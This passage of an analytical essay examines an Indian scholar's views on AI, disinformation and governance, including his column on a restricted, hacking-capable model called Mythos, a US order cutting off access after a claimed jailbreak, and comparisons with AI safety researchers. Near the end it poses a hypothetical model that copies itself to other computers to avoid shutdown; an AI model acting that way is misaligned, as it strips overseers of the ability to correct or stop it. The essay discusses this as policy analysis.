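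The report helps to reconcile Shah's two positions in Salzburg. Shah and Majumdar conclude that disinformation has global dimensions but operates locally, with technology that is often shared and political effects that depend on the place. They also object that researchers treat cases from Asia as regional exceptions and cases from the Global North as models for everyone. Shah and his co-authors had made nearly the same complaint about "the internet in India".

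### From theory to workshops

Shah's studio has tried to put situated knowledge into practice, most ambitiously in a week-long course with CREA, the feminist organisation he advises. The Digital Narratives Studio's *Possible AIs* (2025) invited applications for a pilot to run in Hong Kong from 31 October to 6 November 2025, with thirty places for people involved in human rights or feminist movements. Applicants did not need technical expertise. The teachers included a machine-learning researcher and scholars of culture and technology. Participants were to end each day by making a "prototype fragment" that expressed a value such as care or refusal, and on the last day to combine the fragments into designs for other kinds of AI.

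The course's cost and language limited whose knowledge it could include. The lower course fee was $2,000, plus $250 for registration, and participants paid for their own flights and most meals. There were few scholarships. The course was taught in English without formal translation. A village organiser who speaks only Tamil could hardly have taken part, despite having much to teach the others.

The second project is a network of researchers and activists. The Digital Narratives Studio's *:GAIN* (2025) describes its subject as misinformation that generative AI makes easier, especially where it affects people working on gender and sexual rights, free expression and climate justice. Canada's International Development Research Centre funds the network, and the studio runs it with DAKILA, a Philippine group of artists and activists, and DAKILA's Active Vista Center. Members are to share experience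 directly between countries of the South instead of sending it to Western universities to interpret. They plan to produce a lexicon, a set of case studies and a joint position paper.

Both projects depend on the term "Global South", which critics say lumps together places with little in common and hides inequality within each of them. The nine-country report has a similar problem because it includes Japan and Taiwan, which are rich and make much of the world's advanced technology. The label also affected the price of the Hong Kong course. People who worked with Global South organisations paid half as much as donors and international organisations, but the call did not define "Global South". A well-funded group in Singapore might have qualified for the lower fee, while a Roma group in Slovakia might have needed a scholarship.

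The studio seems aware of the difficulty. It says of :GAIN that "it is impossible to produce a comprehensive global south analysis", and promises comparable cases instead. This is a sensible way to use the term "Global South". It can bring together people who suspect they share a problem, but the case studies then have to show whether they do. For fees and scholarships, a test based on income and exclusion would be fairer than one based on geography.

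The third project was much smaller. The Digital Narratives Studio's *Building a Relational Language Model* (2026) advertised a two-hour workshop on 4 May 2026, which Shah hosted with Alexandra Juhasz, a film professor at Brooklyn College. Participants were to "aggregate" knowledge themselves, through conversation and shared interpretation, and compare this with what a language model does. The plan did not involve building software, despite the title. It resembles Shah's earlier proposal that information should gain value from the people who make it together.

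The studio does not yet list published results from any of the three. Its project page, *Reimagining Technologies*, has descriptions and calls for participants but no prototypes, findings or evaluations. The studio and CREA have nevertheless announced a second Possible AIs course, in Bangkok from 19 to 26 January 2027. The method would be much easier to judge with an account of what the first group designed and whether anyone used it afterwards.

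### Is pessimism a luxury?

Payal Arora, a digital anthropologist at Utrecht University, objects more broadly to critics of technology, arguing in *From Pessimism to Promise* (2024) that despair about it is a luxury for people who already enjoy its benefits. Most of the world's young people live in poorer countries. Many see digital tools as a way to learn, earn and express themselves, and have too much to lose by giving up on them. The survey figures from China and Indonesia fit this account, although online surveys in poorer countries tend to reach people who are richer and more urban than average.

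Shah shares some of this impatience. The Digital Narratives Studio criticises a "politics of despair", meaning stories of doom that leave people resigned and inactive, and says it wants to move towards hope. But while Arora finds hope in what people already do with the tools they have, the studio describes digital technologies as "architected with violence and harm" and puts its hope in alternatives that mostly don't exist yet.

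A young woman in Lucknow might practise English with a chatbot every night because she can't afford a tutor. Arora would count her progress as a reason for optimism, and a critic who ignored it would be deciding for her what matters, as Shah accuses Silicon Valley of doing. Shah could reply that the student's gain doesn't settle what the company owes the worker in Nairobi who made the chatbot fit to use. That is a good argument for paying the worker properly, but it gives the student no reason to stop using the chatbot. She would need a better alternative, which Shah's projects have yet to offer.

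## How does Shah want AI governed, and how does this relate to AI safety?

Shah's workshops are about AI that mostly doesn't exist yet, but his newspaper columns deal with existing companies. One from January 2025 gives an idea of what he thinks overseeing them involves. Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, had just announced that it would replace its professional fact-checkers, starting in the United States, with Community Notes, in which users correct each other's posts and rate the corrections. According to CJR, an American journalism review, Meta had put more than $100 million into fact-checking since 2016, and its partners included around a dozen Indian newsrooms.

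The Berkman Klein Center's *Mark Zuckerberg’s gamble and the risks of privatising digital public spaces* quotes one sentence of the column. In it, Shah describes oversight as a mix of human and automated work, developed over time, to detect, flag and examine harmful speech and decide what to do about it. On this account, a company can weaken oversight by getting rid of the people who do one of these jobs, even if its rules stay the same.

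Later evidence from India supports his worry. TIA (2025), an alliance that includes Indian fact-checkers, told Meta's Oversight Board that by early December 2025 users had rated just 55 notes in Indian languages as helpful enough to show. A note appears only when people who usually disagree approve of it, which takes 14 days on average worldwide, while a rumour can start a riot within a few hours. Fact-checkers have an interest in this finding, but TIA adds that independent studies of Meta's own notes found a similar imbalance between languages.

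Shah's description leaves open who should be in charge. Meta set up the fact-checking programme, paid for it and ended it when it chose to, so the oversight he was defending already depended on a private company's goodwill. His May 2026 column on Claude Mythos is about that dependence.

### What Mythos could do

Anthropic announced Mythos in April 2026 but did not release it to the public. ThePrint's *AI model Claude Mythos has alarmed the US* (2026) reports that in tests the model found thousands of unknown security flaws, across every major operating system and browser, and wrote code to exploit them. Some of the flaws were more than twenty years old. Through a programme called Project Glasswing, Anthropic gave access to about 40 organisations, including Microsoft, Apple, Google and the Linux Foundation, so that they could repair their software before attackers had an equally capable tool.

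Britain's AI Security Institute tested Mythos independently. Kapoor and Zutshi report that it solved 73 percent of a set of expert-level hacking tasks that no AI had completed before April 2025. It also carried out a simulated attack on a company's network from start to finish. The simulation had no active defenders or security tools, so the result is weak evidence of how Mythos would do against a well-protected bank.

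### From a commons to a slowdown

Shah's column, published under the headlines *Now, only damage control is possible* and *iMessage from Claude Mythos* (The Indian Express, 2026), begins with the digital commons, meaning infrastructure, code and data that many people build and use and no single firm owns. He mentions Linux, the free operating system, and the QR code, which its inventors patented but let everyone use. He argues that this commons long depended on the people who built and maintained it, the publics who used and adapted it, and the governments that were supposed to regulate it.

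His next premise is that large language models have upset all three. Companies build them from public data, open technical work and "public labour", then negotiate how to govern them "behind closed doors". This describes Mythos well but is less accurate for models that developers let anyone download and alter, so Shah's complaint is really about closed models.

He then argues that companies have made regulation "the last line of redress", in the words of the Berkman Klein Center's summary, when it should have been the first defence. He concludes that Mythos signals "the end of the internet as a public utility". That goes too far, because the Linux Foundation was among the first to receive the model and could use it to repair software that everyone shares.

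The last premise is that a capability like this is dangerous once it exists, whether or not anyone deploys it. Shah compares Mythos to a watchman with no ethics who looks for cracks in a building and is the only one able to protect it. He doubts that Anthropic's restraint will last, and expects others to catch up and show no restraint. The record partly supports him. One rival had caught up before the column appeared. OpenAI revealed a similar model, GPT-5.4-Cyber, a week after Anthropic unveiled Mythos, according to Open Magazine's *Why the Hands-Off Approach to AI Regulation Is Ending*. But OpenAI limited its release too. Anthropic held back for about two months, then on 9 June released Fable 5, a public version of Mythos with added safeguards.

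From these premises Shah concludes that it is too late for regulation and AI needs slowing down, a claim that appears in one of the headlines. Taken literally, its two halves conflict, because slowing an unwilling industry would require regulation. A more charitable reading is that rules written for one product at a time will always lag behind development, while a limit on the pace of development would not.

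### Ask, build or slow down

Two other Indian commentators had responded to Mythos in the preceding weeks, with quite different advice. K.B.S. Sidhu, a retired senior civil servant, wrote in ThePrint that the government should telephone Anthropic and ask to join Glasswing. India's instant-payment system handles over 20 billion transactions a month, and Sidhu wanted to use Mythos to find its flaws before an enemy did. He then wanted new laws requiring developers of AI with serious offensive abilities to notify the authorities before deploying it, and requiring banks to test their defences against AI attacks.

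Sidhu feared Beijing and Moscow and trusted Anthropic, at least for the moment. He also distrusted appeals to digital patriotism. The government had moved 1.2 million official email accounts to Zoho, an Indian company, and Sidhu thought ministers had overlooked Zoho's security record out of pride.

Pranesh Prakash, a technology lawyer and policy analyst, advised nearly the opposite in *The fear around Mythos is also self-serving AI hype* (2026). He accepted that language models were changing computer security but thought Mythos was oversold, since a security firm had reproduced many of its published findings with smaller models that anyone can download. Most successful attacks use known flaws that nobody has fixed, so he argued that India needed cheap tools it could run and modify itself more than it needed the best model. Any defence that relied on Mythos could vanish on "a whim of US foreign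 policy".

Prakash also complained that American companies and officials compared AI to nuclear weapons to hold back Chinese and Indian competitors. Two days later, Shah made the same comparison in the same newspaper. Both value the digital commons, but Prakash thought open tools could still defend it, while Shah thought the danger had already changed the conditions for defending it. Arun, a former editor at the Economic Times, suggested that the Indian state could fund its own AI companies.

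### The June cut-off

A US government order tested these positions within weeks. On 12 June the government, citing national security, ordered Anthropic to block all foreign nationals, wherever they lived, from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic switched both models off for all customers to be sure of complying, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026). Chowdhury (2026), in the Economic Times podcast *Mythos Blocked*, said the order was prompted by a claimed jailbreak, a way of getting round a model's safeguards. India had only just gained access to Mythos through Glasswing.

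The ban on Fable 5 lasted about two weeks. When it ended, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said that officials had worked with Anthropic to ensure the model's "alignment" with American interests (Fortune, 2026). Mythos 5 came back more slowly. Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* said that selected American organisations got it first, while Anthropic was still discussing its foreign partners with the government.

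Sidhu's plan was feasible, since India did get access. But he had assumed that Anthropic decided who could use the model, and in June the US government made that decision. Even brief access may have been useful, because any flaw India had already fixed stayed fixed.

Prakash had predicted almost exactly this. The cut-off proved him right about dependence, but it didn't show that open tools are good enough. Mythos outperformed every other model in the British tests, and reproducing a published flaw is easier than finding it. Attackers can also download open models, which nobody can take back once they are released.

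These events only partly bear out Shah's claim about "the shrinking power that governments have". One government took a leading model away from the whole world three days after its public launch, and India's government could do nothing about it. State power had become more unequal, which is a different problem from shrinking. Shah and his co-authors had warned in their 2022 book against forgetting that the state is also a technology power, and his 2026 column would have been stronger if he had applied this to the United States.

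The Stimson Center's *We Can't Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* raises another difficulty. Officials can use export controls and government reviews of new models to protect the public, but also to punish companies that displease them. Anthropic had recently clashed publicly with the government over military use of its models. The June order also restricted who could use the models without requiring Anthropic to stop developing anything, so it did not test the slowdown Shah wanted.

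### Did Shah change his mind?

Shah's policy views had moved much closer to those of the signatories of the pause letter he criticised in 2024. His nuclear comparison is at least as alarming as the letter's language.

Shah's diagnosis changed less than his view on policy. He had objected to a description of AI that left out its history, but had not argued that companies should carry on at full speed. In the 2026 column he starts with the history of the commons and locates the danger in who holds power. It was reasonable for him to change his mind about policy, because he had better evidence by then. The 2023 signatories were mostly worried about systems that nobody had built, whereas Mythos had already found the flaws.

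The column is harder to reconcile with Shah's earlier comments about despair. In 2024 he warned that people give up when they hear that AI is too big to influence, and in January 2026 he was still asking readers to imagine other kinds of AI. By May he was writing that others would build what Anthropic had built, and that once a capacity exists, "it becomes normalised, and we adapt to it". An editor may have written the gloomy headlines, but Shah wrote these lines, and a reader who believed them might well conclude that imagining alternatives was pointless.

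### Where Shah and AI safety researchers agree

No AI safety researcher appears to have replied to Shah directly, so a comparison has to rely on their separate writings. Shah and AI safety researchers agree on more than his criticism of the pause letter suggests.

Shah doesn't think companies can be left to restrain themselves. He allows that Anthropic might "loosely" have a sense of ethics, but not enough to stop it from releasing Mythos to its partners. Many safety researchers want binding rules for much the same reason, and even Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has said that governments should be able to block the release of models that fail safety tests. There are grounds for suspicion in a commentary from the National University of Singapore, which noted that on the day in June 2026 when Anthropic published a proposal for a pause, the Financial Times reported that the company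 had placed engineers inside the US National Security Agency to help use Mythos for offensive hacking.

They also agree that a model can be dangerous before its release, though for different reasons. Safety researchers worry that someone will steal it, or that it will do harm while its developers test it or use it internally. Shah is concerned with how other people change their plans because of it. In April 2026, while Mythos was still a restricted preview, the White House budget office was preparing to give it to federal departments, according to Fortune (2026). In the same report, the safety researcher Yoshua Bengio said that Mythos showed the problem of concentrated power.

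People on both sides also support slowing down. Amodei told CBS News in September 2026 that the speed of progress was a "warning sign that we need to slow down". This might not reassure Shah much, since the public is again waiting for a company to decide.

### Where they differ

The main disagreement is about what causes the danger. *At the UN and in Washington, Leaders Clash on Approach to AI* (Hendrix, 2026) reports two speeches from the same week in September. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, warned the Security Council that people could lose control of the future to AI. António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, warned that power was passing from governments to a handful of companies and individuals. Shah's column is much closer to Guterres's view, though the two fears are compatible and Bengio has both.

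Two imaginary cases show how Shah's concerns differ from those of AI safety researchers. In the first, a public laboratory with an elected board builds a model that copies itself to other computers to avoid being shut down. Democratic ownership would answer much of Shah's complaint, but a safety researcher would be just as frightened as if a company had built the model. In the second, a single firm owns a model as capable as Mythos that obeys its owner perfectly. A researcher who worried only about loss of control would think the hardest problem had been solved, while Shah would think it had barely been addressed.

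This affects what each side expects from alignment, the technical work of making a model behave according to intended values. Shah writes that Mythos has no ethics, and a safety researcher could reply that alignment is meant to correct that fault. A model that reliably refused to help criminals would be a better watchman. But somebody would still have to decide who counts as a criminal, and Shah's account of the commons implies that builders, publics and governments should all have a say. Safety researchers disagree among themselves about who should decide, and many would accept a regulator advised by technical experts. Lutnick's use of "alignment" to mean agreement with American interests shows why the question matters outside the United States.

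### Alignment with whose values?

In *Decolonial AI Alignment* (2023), Kush Varshney, a researcher at IBM, tries to connect the decolonial critique to the technical work. Varshney argues that earlier decolonial writers on AI covered the extraction of labour and data but hardly looked at alignment. The paper accuses companies of moral absolutism, arguing that when a company treats its own, usually Western, ethics as correct for everybody and builds them into a model that others can't change, it repeats what colonial rulers did when they replaced local moral systems.

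Varshney proposes three kinds of openness: developers should share the models themselves, involve society in aligning them, and include kinds of knowledge that colonial rule pushed aside. The proposal's moral theory comes from Hindu philosophy, in particular *viśeṣa-dharma*, the idea that right conduct depends partly on a person's situation.

Low-rank adaptation makes it practical for a community to adapt a language model that a company has already trained. The method leaves the model's original numbers unchanged and trains a much smaller set to add to them, which takes far less computing power. Varshney's example of local adaptation is UlizaLlama. Jacaranda Health, which works in East Africa, built it by training Meta's Llama 2 model further on 322 million tokens (words or parts of words) of Kiswahili and teaching it to answer questions about health and farming.

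This would suit much of what Shah wants, and it shows that alignment doesn't have to mean one company's rules for the world. But it works best where the people who choose the values also live with the results. A clinic in Mombasa can reasonably decide how a chatbot should talk to pregnant women. But if a group adapts a model as capable as Mythos to attack hospitals, the patients have no say, and the openness that helped the clinic also helps the attackers. Local values can also be unjust to some of the people who live under them. People have long used Hindu ideas about duties that vary with a person's position to justify caste, so a community adapting a model this way would need to hear from Dalits, who are at the bottom of the caste order, as well as from its philosophers.

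### Who would do the slowing?

In the column's opening and closing passages, Shah does not say who should slow AI down or by what rule. A government could limit the computing power that companies use for training, require a licence for each new model, or restrict what they sell, and these would have very different effects. The pause letter at least specified a period and a threshold. Rival states have agreed to limit weapons before, so a commentary carried by Singapore Law Watch goes too far in calling a coordinated slowdown impossible while companies and countries compete so hard. But anyone who proposes a slowdown has to explain why the first to slow down wouldn't lose.

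He also leaves open how poorer countries would fare, though some would welcome the time. That same month, a commentator in ThePrint argued for a pause because older workers can't retrain fast enough and AI mainly strengthens employers and owners of capital. Software services provide many skilled jobs in India, so a slower pace could matter a good deal there.

A badly timed slowdown could make countries in the Global South less secure. If development had stopped on the day Shah's column appeared, Mythos would have stayed with its first partners, most of them American. They could have kept repairing their own systems while an electricity board in Bihar waited for someone to check its software. Unless a slowdown came with a duty to share the repairs and help for places that can't install them, it would protect the countries that were already ahead.
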